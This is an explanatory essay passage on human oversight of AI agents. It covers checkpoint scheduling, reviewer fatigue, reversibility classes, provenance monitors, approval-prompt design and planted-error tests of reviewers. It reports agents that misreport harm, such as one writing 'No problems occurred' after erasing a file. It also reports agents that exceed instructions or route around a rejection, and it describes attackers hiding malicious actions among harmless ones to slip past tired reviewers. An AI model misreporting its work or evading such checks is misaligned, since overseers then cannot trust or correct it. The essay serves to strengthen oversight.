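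The 13.54% also appears to come only from trials in which the agent made a mistake. Each participant did one extra trial without an error, but the statistics match the 144 pairs of trials that had one. On a flawless run, intermediate checks can only add time. At the accuracy rates used in the study, about a third of runs would be flawless, so the average saving over all runs would probably be smaller. (Runs with several errors might save more, and the experiment didn't include any.)

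Participants compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so their preference doesn't show that calculating it was worthwhile. They might have liked evenly spaced checkpoints just as much. In simulations, the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random schedule. How often the agent asks therefore seems to matter more than where it asks, at least when all steps are equally likely to fail. When Zhou and colleagues gave four of 16 simulated steps a success rate of only 75%, the best schedule put more of its checks there.

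### Fewer checks for better agents

The case for intermediate checks rested partly on benchmarks in which agents completed 30% to 60% of tasks. Those agents used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are long out of date. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, doubled on its own staff's hardest tasks between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

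The model accounts for such progress by spreading out the checks. In a simulated task with 16 steps, it placed checkpoints at nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less. When the agent was right 99% of the time, the only checkpoint was at the end. For a good agent on a short task, the model therefore puts the only check at the end, an arrangement that participants disliked.

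Long tasks still need checks along the way. When errors are rare, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

√(2*c* / ((1 − *p*) × (*s* + *r*))).

Zhou and colleagues don't give this rule, but it follows from their formula. One of their simulations assumed 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. With those times, the agent should ask roughly every 4 steps if it is right 90% of the time, every 12 at 99% and every 39 at 99.9%. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors needs about a third as many checks over the same number of steps, so one that takes on much longer tasks as it improves could ask more times per task than before.

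The system also needs an estimate of *p*. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating them as users approve or correct the work. Another source is the agent's own uncertainty. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed. In the study with eight participants, one agent listed a click on 4 July among its steps, while the screenshot showed 9 July.

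### When the reviewer misses errors

The model assumes that a user who looks at a checkpoint always sees whether the work is right. The same eight participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they knew they were there to check. Some of those errors were ambiguous, such as a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport.

Completion time is a misleading measure when the reviewer is unreliable. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it finishes the two-step task in one unit of time, faster than any careful schedule, but 19% of the results are wrong. An approval also marks all earlier steps as correct, so if the user notices a problem later, the search starts after the step that caused it. The experiment's results cover time and preferences, but not the share of errors that participants caught.

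The model also sets no limit on how many checks a person can do well. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a supply that shrinks with each request. In Turan's simulation, a guard program scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sends the riskier ones to a person. The simulated person catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%.

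If the guard sends everything to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions get through. If it sends only the riskiest 64%, 42% do, because the reviewer is less tired when the dangerous actions arrive. Both figures are high because the actions were deliberately difficult and the guard was poor at sorting them. The result follows from the assumed decline, as Turan acknowledges, and doesn't show how quickly real people tire.

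An attacker could exploit such a decline by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, hiding the malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which paid testers saw a clearly dangerous command in one approval prompt (the message in which an agent asks permission for its next action). Testers blocked the command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point in the session.

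If these figures are roughly right, the simulated reviewer is right to decline but starts far too high. Most of the testers' failures happened before they had time to get very tired. Asking less often might bring a reviewer from 5% back to 17%, which would still be a poor safeguard, so what the prompt shows must matter too.

It may also help if the agent asks about something larger than a single action, such as a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. However, an agent may not follow an approved plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a guarantee of what the agent would do.

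Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action, which could work well for a programmer who can recognize problems, but probably much less well for the participants who didn't know when to look.

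### Which actions count as risky

People have limited attention, so the obvious approach is to save it for the actions that need it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft argued for this in a US government consultation, saying that people should review only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

Somebody then has to decide which actions those are. Turan had three language-model reviewers, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, sort the 125 actions into safe, needing approval, and forbidden. Their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, and this doesn't measure how far human reviewers would agree.

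The instruction "ask about risky actions" leaves a lot open to interpretation. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, so a guard would stop 38 times if it followed the pragmatic reviewer and 80 times if it followed the cautious one.

### Actions that can't be undone

Whether an action can be undone is a more specific question than whether it is risky. It also exposes a gap in the scheduling model, because redoing a step assumes that the agent can go back. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's own context can always be rolled back by cutting off the later part, but its effects on the outside world can only sometimes be reversed.

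Suppose the first of the two steps chooses who should receive an email and the second sends it. At 90% accuracy, the model's recommendation is a single check at the end, after the email has gone. Redoing the work sends another email but doesn't recall the first. With only this check, the agent sends an average of 0.22 wrong emails before it completes the task. If the user also checks the recipients before the email is sent, the average falls to 0.11. The extra check adds 0.79 units of time, so it is worthwhile if a wrong email does more harm than a delay of about seven units. The remaining 0.11 wrong emails come from mistakes in the sending step. To prevent those, the user has to see the email before it goes, but the model's checkpoints come after a step has run.

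Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem. They suggest accounting for money and risk as well as the cost of redoing a step. They also suggest studying checks that would be compulsory before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, each with a default rule for when to ask. The examples come from the paper's list of 536 software tools.

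| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading from a database | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Saving a version of some code | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
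| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending content to outsiders | Never act without authorisation |

The number of requests depends greatly on which actions require confirmation. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Asking about those alone would mean one request in every 125 actions, which a person could plausibly review with care. Waghmare and Sufi tested a broader rule, which asks about anything in the last three classes, on recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that it would have stopped about 22% of the actions. The recordings came from test environments, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the broader rule would tire a reviewer much sooner.

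Their rule also depended on what the agent had done before. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and sending a web request may be routine, but a request sent after reading the file can leak it. Once an agent had read data, the rule treated any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination was on an approved list. It flagged the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks where the researchers could identify one. A simpler rule that stopped only actions that changed something flagged it in only 18. The full rule caught the other 11 because it treated fetching a web page as a possible leak.

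These classes are also open to dispute. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI suggestions, he agreed with the draft class for only 75 and put 67 in a higher class.

### When undo fails

An undo command doesn't guarantee that an action can be fully reversed. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's mistake but also erased any work a colleague had added since. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work when it was in a separate paragraph. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict. Reopening a closed browser tab restored text typed into a simple web form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text typed into a more complex editor.

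A system that saves a copy before each change can sometimes act without asking, if it has tested that it can restore the copy. In the harmless recorded runs, this exception removed just one of 1,904 confirmation requests, because it applied only to adding text to private files.

### Severity

Reversibility doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. Sending an email with a typo is irreversible but usually trivial. Shutting down a hospital's booking system for an hour may be fully reversible, but patients could miss treatment in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore say their classes don't replace a judgement of severity.

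A rough calculation combines the two. Let *L* be the harm from a wrong action that nobody can later undo, expressed as time, and let *d* be the reviewer's detection rate. Ignoring correct actions that the reviewer stops by mistake, asking first is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and the agent is wrong 1% of the time. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, asking is worthwhile when a wrong action would do lasting harm equivalent to more than about 28 minutes of lost time. If the reviewer catches only 5%, like the testers late in their sessions, the threshold rises to about five and a half hours. Most edits to a file with a tested backup fall below both thresholds, and deleting a company's only customer database is far above them. But a reviewer who catches 5% of errors would let 95% of wrong deletions through, so the database needs a block or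 a backup as well as a confirmation request.

Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026, applies similar criteria through an automated check instead of asking a person first. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

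## What an approval prompt shows

A well-timed approval request can still fail, because the person has to judge the action from what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

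Nothing in that request looks wrong. The user lets the agent send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and report.csv is a normal name for a report. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the request itself, for example when the recipient is someone the user has ruled out.

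Even the strict destination rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested would let the file through, because the auditor is an approved destination.

### Recording where a file came from

The user could ask the agent what is in report.csv, but an agent that has misunderstood the instruction may well describe the file as a summary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction to the harm was clear, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

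Hossain and colleagues therefore built a monitor that never reads the agent's account of its work. A recorder logs each tool call the agent actually makes, with its arguments and effects. A tracker uses this log to keep a list of sources for every file. When the agent writes a new file, that file's list includes the sources of everything the agent read to make it. If *L*(*z*) stands for the sources of file *z*, and the agent writes *z*′ from the files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

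*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

Suppose the agent copies the invoice rows into notes.txt, combines notes.txt with a list of suppliers, and saves the result as report.csv. The raw invoices are a source of notes.txt, and therefore of report.csv, whatever the agent calls the files.

The tracker is designed to be cautious, so it keeps a source on the list even if nothing from it ended up in the new file. The list alone also can't settle the auditor's case. The totals come from the same invoice rows, so a proper summary has the same sources as report.csv. To tell the two apart, the monitor has to check whether the agent copied the rows, which it shouldn't do, or only added them up.

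Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instruction and returns one of three results: "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't treated as a sign that the action is safe.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break its instructions. It detected 107 of the violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. At 120 harmless points it raised five false alarms. Without the lists of sources, the monitor detected 48 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. With gaps in the log it detected 51. This is a concern because real tools may not record everything they do.

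### Four rules for the display

The person approving the action still has to understand what the monitor found. Hossain and colleagues designed a display for this, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which follows four rules:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The display quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the recorder, not from the agent's paraphrase. If any of them changes after the review, the system checks again.
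- **State the combined consequence.** One statement joins the pending action to the earlier steps that matter. In the example, it tells the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor.
- **Make every claim checkable.** The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and missing evidence appears as a gap.

The reviewer sees "summary totals only" at the top of the display and "raw invoice rows" further down, and has to notice the conflict because the display doesn't call the action a violation. Hossain and colleagues left out the monitor's verdict so that their experiment would test only how the facts were organised. A commercial product would have less reason to withhold the verdict, though reviewers who saw it might simply follow it.

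### Testing four prompts

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer reviewed 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Twenty volunteers saw each of the four prompts, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
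|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The arguments, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means more demanding work.

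With the conventional prompt, volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though reviewing requests was their only task. Adding the arguments, the instruction and the log to the prompt cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and organising the same facts around the consequence cut them by another 8.3 points.

The advantage of that last step is uncertain. After adjustment for factors such as task type and number of steps, the difference was −7.9 points (95% credible interval −19.7 to 3.8), so the consequence display may have been no better than the log. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. The evidence that the display saved time is slightly stronger, but the interval for the time saved runs from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

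Approvals of legitimate requests also fell with each prompt, which would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are unsafe. At the study's rates, reviewers using the conventional prompt would approve 5.5 of the unsafe requests, and those using the consequence display would approve 2.4. Those using the consequence display would also reject about 60 more legitimate requests and, judging by the median times, spend nearly five more hours reading. The extra rejections and reading time are probably worth it for sending confidential files, but not for saving a draft. Reviewers who see one unsafe request in a hundred would probably also be less alert than the study's volunteers, who saw one in two.

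### Where the display fell short

Volunteers with the consequence display still approved 7 of 40 local violations, even though the request alone was enough to reveal the problem and the user's restriction was on the same screen. Organising the facts better can't do much if the reviewer doesn't compare the request with the restriction.

The display also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the display. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed for such cases, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. That may be right, but these cases weren't unusually hard for people using the display, who approved 23% of them and 24% of unsafe requests overall. Surprisingly, people with the log approved fewer of these violations than of the others (23% compared with 36%), though with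 only 30 decisions this could easily be chance.

A more serious limitation is that every consequence statement in the experiment was correct. In use, the statement would depend on the monitor, which recognised 89.2% of violations in its own test. If reviewers stopped 75.8% of those, as they did in the experiment, and none of the rest, they would stop 67.6% overall, almost the same as the 67.5% that volunteers stopped with the plain log. This estimate is too pessimistic, since a reviewer could still spot a problem in the file's history, but it shows that monitor errors could quickly cancel the advantage. A confidently worded statement that leaves out the important step might also reassure people who would otherwise have read the log.

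The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this on two agents running on small open models, with 120 runs per agent designed to produce a violation. Blocking every action the monitor labeled a violation or unknown cut the share of runs with a forbidden action from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and asking people about the unknowns, which seems a better use of reviewers than having them confirm violations the monitor has already detected.

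### Commands that hide their effects

The prompts in everyday coding tools are closer to the first two in the experiment. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problems. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these and an uninformative prompt in 31, so at least six involved both.

In one example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt shows a line of shell code that checks whether the file exists, prints an error message if it doesn't, makes the replacement and then searches the file. The user has to read this code to find out that it changes only one word.

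A short, routine-looking command like "python3 setup.py" can hide even more, because it runs whatever code is in setup.py. The prompt would look the same if that code deleted the user's documents, so reading the prompt more carefully doesn't help.

These counts don't measure how often user review fails, because people post about agents that wipe their files and rarely about approvals that went well. The labels are also partly an AI agent's work. The researchers defined them using 100 reports, had the agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. Most of the problems had several causes, with the model's own behaviour contributing to 168 and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218.

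Zhong and colleagues propose showing users what a command did instead of asking them to predict it. Their file system, YoloFS, lets the agent run commands but keeps the changes separate from the real files. The user then sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and needed less input from the user.

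This works for changes to files because the user can discard them. Discarding changes can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file instead of the command. YoloFS also doesn't cover email, so it would list report.csv as a new file but would not stop the agent from emailing it.

### How often people approve

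Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026. Like the override rate for drug alerts, an approval rate doesn't show whether people decided correctly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews.

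The settings people choose are better evidence that they have stopped looking at the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. Both companies were promoting automated checks at the time, but the behaviour is easy to understand given the number of prompts.

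In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions given by Trębacz and colleagues, 720 would have needed manual approval. At the median times in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, answering 720 prompts would take more than three hours with the conventional prompt and more than six and a half with the consequence display. Better prompts are therefore practical only if the agent asks for approval much less often.

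A single click can also approve more than the action on the screen. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or that type of action for the whole session. In the "hello" example, one option was to stop asking about the command that edits files in place. A user who chose it would see a change to one word but would also permit later edits to other files.

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review doesn't make up for this, because a leaked password or a deleted file may leave no trace in the code.

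In a survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. This may be because the heaviest users of agents both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but a survey can't establish that. The finding suggests that warning people about incidents won't be enough to make them review actions closely.

Software that learns from past approvals can make the problem worse. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so an agent shouldn't treat them as evidence of a lasting preference.

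Asking users to write their own rules in advance may not solve this either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an AI model. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The consequence display also has a problem, because it needs a clear instruction to quote and many instructions people give are less clear than "Summary totals only."

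### Editing the action instead of approving it

Most approval prompts offer only yes or no, so a person who spots a mistake can't fix it there. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, compares this with an alternative called return of control, using the example of an agent that books time off for employees.

With simple confirmation, the employee sees a request for three days off and clicks "Confirm" or "Reject". If the employee confirms, the agent books the leave. With return of control, the agent prepares the request but doesn't carry it out. The company's application shows the employee a form with the number of days and the start date already filled in. If the employee notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, they can change the date before submitting the form. The application then books the leave.

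The form makes a mistake easier to correct. With a yes-or-no prompt, the employee has to reject the request, explain what is wrong and wait for a new one, which makes approving a nearly correct request tempting. But an employee can also submit a completed form without reading it, or correct one field and miss a mistake in another, as physicians did when they edited AI-drafted replies.

Editing can also invalidate earlier checks. In the example, the agent checks that the employee has enough leave for three days before it hands over the form. If the employee then changes the 3 to 100, only the application can catch the problem. If the developer relied on the agent's check, letting people edit would make the system less safe.

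Return of control also doesn't guarantee that a person sees the action. According to AWS, the application can show the action to a user, but can also validate, change or reject it. An insurer or hospital that bought such a system would need to ask what its application does with the action.

AWS doesn't report how many mistakes people catch with either method. Editing probably helps most when the person already knows the correct value, such as the first day of a holiday. It would help little with the auditor's file, because the form would contain a file name and a recipient that both look right, and correcting the mistake would require a new file.

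Even a user who spotted the problem and clicked "Reject" might not have prevented it. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If the user refuses only the sending of report.csv, the agent could paste the same invoice rows into the body of an email and ask again.

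## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Hossain and colleagues wrote the unsafe requests themselves, so they could count how many of those requests people approved. A company monitoring its own reviewers doesn't know which outputs were wrong, but it can plant errors, which are known mistakes that a tester puts in front of reviewers to see whether they notice. The tester blocks each planted error before it can do harm. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for about 25 years.

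### Fake weapons in real luggage

Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that new scanners at US airports would randomly show screeners images of weapons that weren't there and record their responses. Many airports now use this technique, called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, explain that the software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the same bag again without the fake item, because it could also contain a real weapon. If the software added nothing, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

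A screener's detection rate is the share of fake items they spot. To test whether this rate reflects how well screeners find real items, Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The detection rates predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Earlier evidence was weaker. One study found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

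This study supports using planted images to measure how well screeners perform. It can't show that the images improve performance, because every screener saw them. The argument that planted images improve performance is based on research about rare targets.

### Why people miss rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 people look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one display in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. At the lowest frequency, each person looked at 2,000 displays, 20 of which contained a tool.

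When targets are rare, people are less willing to call a doubtful object a target. They also answer "no" faster and look at fewer objects before giving up, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. This is often sensible, since a faint outline that might be a tool probably isn't one if tools hardly ever appear. It also reduces false alarms. But it works badly in airports and hospitals, where a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

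Some misses in such experiments are slips by people who have got used to pressing "no". Chen and Howe (2016) recount in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct their last answer removed the effect in easy searches but not in harder ones.

The effect also seems to occur among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the department had missed in daily work. The radiologists also knew that the second reading was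 an experiment, but Evans and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

Miss rates vary too much between tasks for one task's rate to predict the rate in an approval queue. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

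The effect can even reverse. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) discusses a simple sorting task in which people widened a category when examples of it became rare. Feedback on whether their answers were right seems to influence which way people shift. A reviewer who decides whether a payment is "suspicious" is partly sorting and partly searching, so if serious errors became rare, they might miss more of them or start to reject unusual but harmless payments.

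### When the model improves

If reviewers behave like the people looking for tools, they will miss a larger share of errors when the model improves. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer misses 16% of the errors. A new model gets only 10 of 1,000 wrong, and the reviewer now misses 30%. The number of errors that get through falls from 16 to 3, so the new model is still much safer. But a company that assumed its reviewer still caught 84% of errors would expect 1.6 to get through instead of 3. It would also be paying for the same amount of reading to catch 7 errors instead of 84.

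The new model's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower the detection rate further. The mammography study ruled out this effect by using the same cancers in both settings.

Planting errors could help by making errors less rare. In one series of visual search experiments, researchers tried several remedies for missing rare targets, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. This remedy also raised false alarms, and Chen and Howe note that its benefit wears off within a few dozen trials.

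Chen and Howe instead planted targets continuously, so that 44% of images contained one. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing sign that they had got better at telling images with targets from those without. In studies of baggage screeners and of specialists who check for cervical cancer, bursts did improve that ability. If a payment can't be reversed, making reviewers more willing to stop it may be worthwhile even if their judgement doesn't improve.

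The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of trials and a gun in 1%. Searching for the frequent bottle did not make people better at finding the gun. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more of whichever type of target was rarer, even when the total number of targets stayed the same. If a bank planted only wrong amounts, its reviewers might therefore be no better at spotting wrong account numbers, and perhaps worse.

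An easier approach is to change the question reviewers answer. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments in which the effect was greatly reduced by having people pick the item most like a target every time, whether or not a target was present. An approval screen could similarly have reviewers pick the field most likely to be wrong, though a reviewer with hundreds of proposals might soon start picking at random.

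### What an approval log can show

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues want banks to prove that people really review what AI agents propose. A bank couldn't claim that a person approves an agent's actions just because the software requires a click. If the log showed reflexive approval, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous. The evidence they propose includes planted errors, approval time, edit rate, rejection rate and sampled review quality. They present no test results and say that the thresholds still need work.

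Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments a week and 10 are wrong.

A very short approval time can show that a reviewer isn't reading, as with the 1.2 seconds alleged in the Cigna case. A long time is much weaker evidence that they are, because the reviewer may have been on the phone with the proposal open. In the search experiments, forcing people to take longer did not reduce their misses. The spread of times is probably more useful than the average. Someone who spends eight seconds on everything, from a corrected postcode to a large transfer, is unlikely to be checking the transfers.

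A high edit rate shows that the reviewer engaged with the proposals, but the reviewer may still have missed the errors. Physicians in the inbox-draft simulation often edited a faulty reply and left the error in. The rate should also fall as the agent improves, which could be mistaken for growing carelessness. If the bank set a target for edits, reviewers could meet it by making trivial changes to punctuation.

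The rejection rate has the same weakness as the override rate for drug alerts. A perfect reviewer rejects 10 of the 1,000 payments, and so does one who picks 10 at random. Seeing no rejections is more informative if the bank knows roughly how often the agent makes mistakes. If 1% of payments are wrong, the chance that 300 in a row are correct is about 5%, so a reviewer who approves 300 in a row has probably missed an error.

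Sampled review quality presumably means that a second person re-examines some of the decisions with the full evidence. A great advantage of this method is that the errors are real, but there are few to find. If the first reviewer stops six of the 10 wrong payments, the other four are among roughly 990 approvals. A random sample of 200 approvals has about a 41% chance of including none of the four. The second person may also miss the same errors as the first. The bank also has to examine rejections, or it won't know how many errors the first reviewer stopped.

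### How many planted errors a test needs

Because the bank knows how many errors it planted, it can estimate the share a reviewer catches. If it plants 20 and the reviewer catches 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. A reviewer whose true rate is 75% would catch 12 or fewer about one time in ten, and one whose true rate is 45% would catch 12 or more about one time in eight. A test this small therefore can't separate a mediocre reviewer from a good one. If the reviewer caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

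The airport data give similar numbers. Reliability runs from 0, when differences between people's scores are pure chance, to 1, when they are entirely real. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a rough first sorting, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person.

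Making a test *k* times as long changes its reliability from *r* to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 images and 0.9 requires about 390, according to this formula, which fitted the airport's data. The airport planted items in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to inspect over 13,000 bags to see 390 planted items.

Few approval queues are that busy. A bank could plant errors faster, but adding 20 a week to the 10 real ones would triple the errors its reviewers see, and they might then score better than in an ordinary week. Testing them in a separate session would be worse. In the mammography study, radiologists caught 88% of cancers in the test session but 70% of the same cancers in daily work.

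A team's performance is easier to measure than one person's. If ten reviewers each see 20 planted errors, the bank gets 200 results on how well its confirmation step works, but just 20 on each reviewer. Each radiologist in the mammography study saw only about eight planted cases, and Evans and colleagues reported one miss rate for the whole department.

The bank also needs the false rejection rate, which the hospital study measured using 50 mammograms without cancer. In an approval queue, somebody could check a sample of the rejected payments instead.

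### Plants that look like plants

A planted error that looks artificial measures whether reviewers can spot a test. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. In their own study, scores on planted images still predicted how screeners dealt with real objects, which suggests that unrealistic images don't ruin the measure. But an approval queue offers more clues that an error is planted. For example, a made-up supplier may have no payment history, and a reviewer who notices this can catch planted errors without checking the amounts.

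Evans and colleagues gave each planted mammogram a fictitious name and patient number with a suitable history, and no radiologist reported recognising one. A bank could take an old payment with a known correct answer and change one detail, while leaving an invoice that contradicts the change. Without that evidence, the test would be unfair because even a careful reviewer couldn't catch the error. If reviewers repeatedly miss a kind of error that the evidence reveals, the bank should check whether the screen makes that evidence hard to find before blaming the reviewers.

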